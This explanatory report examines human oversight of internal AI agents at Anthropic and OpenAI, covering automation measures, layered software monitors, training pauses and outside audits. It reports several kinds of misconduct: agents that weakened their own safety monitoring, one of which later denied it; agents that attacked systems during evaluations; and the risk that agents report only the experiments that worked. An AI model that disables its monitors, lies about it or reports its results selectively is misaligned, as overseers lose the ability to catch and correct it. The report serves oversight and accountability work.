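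Anthropic's index covers more kinds of work. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Work that takes people more time counts for more in the index. No category reached the top grade, at which AI works with no human involvement. Because Claude models did both the investigating and the grading, their judgements affect the estimate of how much Claude does. An outside grader using the same records would make the result more convincing.

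Of the four figures, the share of code written by AI is the least informative about oversight, because an agent can write 90% of a person's code whether that person reads every line or none. It is also a poor measure of research output. In a 2025 discussion on Redwood Research's blog, the original poster guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

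### How much of it people can follow

In October 2026, OpenAI's researchers each ran an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, of agent work per day, according to The Rundown AI. A researcher who spent eight hours only reviewing that work could give about ten minutes to each hour of it. More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day.

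The running time of agents in OpenAI's research organisation increased quickly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), agents worked fewer total workdays than people before June, but in mid-August the organisation averaged 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday. Running time is a crude measure, because an agent may spend an hour waiting for an experiment to finish.

OpenAI says that over the six months before September, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This is encouraging, though many of those interventions may have been extra instructions rather than corrections. OpenAI also says that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". High-level planning made up a very small share of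 the text its agents produced.

These are the decisions people most need to keep, but agents increasingly supply the information used to make them. If an agent runs ten experiments and reports only the three that worked, a researcher can make a careful decision and still get it wrong. Some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about agents' research judgement and "AI slop", so at least some are reading the output critically.

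Colleagues may also see less of one another's problems. Several OpenAI teams used to hold sessions where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over troubleshooting, and one team stopped the sessions. This saves time, but if three agents each fix the same odd failure separately, there may be nobody who notices the pattern. An engineer who heard about the failure from three people might realise that something was wrong with the system.

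Anthropic has described a case in which Claude diagnosed and repaired a fault in a data pipeline, tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer had one important decision to make instead of dozens. The value of that decision depends on what Claude showed the engineer and whether the engineer checked any of it.

### Monitoring by software and supervision by people

Software does the first round of checking at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic uses one system to check agents' actions before they run and another to check their work afterwards. According to IT之家, the first system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. That is over 21,000 blocked actions in a month. The low rate alone doesn't show whether agents rarely try anything dangerous or the system misses many dangerous actions.

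The second system produces the 100,000 records a week. If each took an hour to read, Anthropic would need 2,500 full-time staff to read them all, but just over one to read the 50 passed to people.

How much misbehaviour people find therefore depends on how well the software ranks the cases. If 200 of the 100,000 records showed serious misbehaviour, people would see only a quarter of those 200, even with a perfect ranking. That might be enough to discover a fault that many agents share, because one good example can lead staff to the rest. It would be much less useful for catching a single unusual act, which the software might rank low because it resembles nothing seen before.

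In March 2026, OpenAI used a model to review its coding agents' actions and reasoning after their sessions had ended, and sent suspicious cases to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). By late October, it had four automated layers of monitoring, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The first uses activation probes, which look for warning signs in the numbers a model computes internally. The next three are a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. The company lists "human response" after these four layers.

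OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This is a substantial commitment, because the July attacks came from agents in evaluations. But it doesn't specify how closely OpenAI watches weaker models, and one of the models involved in the break-in at Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol, was older than Astra. Complete coverage also doesn't guarantee detection. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found several gaps in the system as it stood on 21 July, before OpenAI's later changes.

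Agents can also interfere with the software that monitors them. In October, OpenAI disclosed that internal agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one later denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A company therefore needs to keep its monitoring controls, like its logs, where agents can't change them.

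Monitoring of this kind does not by itself put a human on the loop, because the monitor may only create an alert, which a person may read the next day or misjudge, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June. To judge whether people meaningfully supervise internal agents, an outsider would need to know how long people take to respond to alerts, how often they stop an agent, and how often they fail to stop one when they should. An outsider cannot learn any of this from Anthropic's published counts of flagged and blocked actions.

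Still, software is the only practical way to check a billion decisions a month, and Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that people would do worse at most of them. But nobody knows how long these methods will keep working. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, their limits are poorly understood, and some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

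### Decisions to slow down

People have the most control over internal agents when they can delay the work itself. In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

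The 14-day wait matters more for oversight than the longer delay, because it gives staff time to study a model before it helps build its successor. How much they learn will depend on how they use that time. Ordinary tests missed the faults in OpenAI's long-running model, which the company discovered by letting staff use it, so two weeks of the usual tests could miss similar faults.

Restricting one model can also shift work to others. OpenAI reported that in the week after it restricted Astra to more secure environments in August, the computing power devoted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but other models' share of the hardware grew enough to offset about 85% of the drop. The restriction reduced work involving the most dangerous model, as intended, but the people supervising research did not have much less to supervise.

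### What outsiders can check

METR has done most of the published outside checking. METR (2026) reports that a three-week test of part of Anthropic's monitoring and security in March found several new weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed. None seriously undermined the main claims in the company's risk report. This test and the one at OpenAI are much better evidence than a company's own description, because someone with inside access was trying to make the system fail.

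But the companies decide how much access to grant and can limit what outsiders publish. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that evidence had been redacted. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence they can't see, which is reasonable for one careful organisation but a fragile basis for public oversight.

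Outside checks are expensive too. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR's investigators spent about $400,000 on AI to analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack, and repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text they could process. Few universities or regulators could pay for many such investigations, and outsiders who use AI to read agents' records face the same doubts about its reliability as the companies do.

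A more permanent arrangement would place evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to its own risk assessors', to verify safety practices and report incidents. Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) describe the approach in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*. They call AI monitors the main oversight of internal agents and propose that evaluators test specific claims about the monitors, such as that they cover every internal use and would detect agents running without permission.

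Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it would supply the evaluators, but the proposal addresses a real weakness. A visitor who spends three weeks at a company can describe its monitoring at that time, but the company may change its models and monitors a month later. Embedded evaluators could repeat their tests after each change. They would be most useful if they also checked how quickly someone acts on an alert and whether that person has the authority to stop the work.
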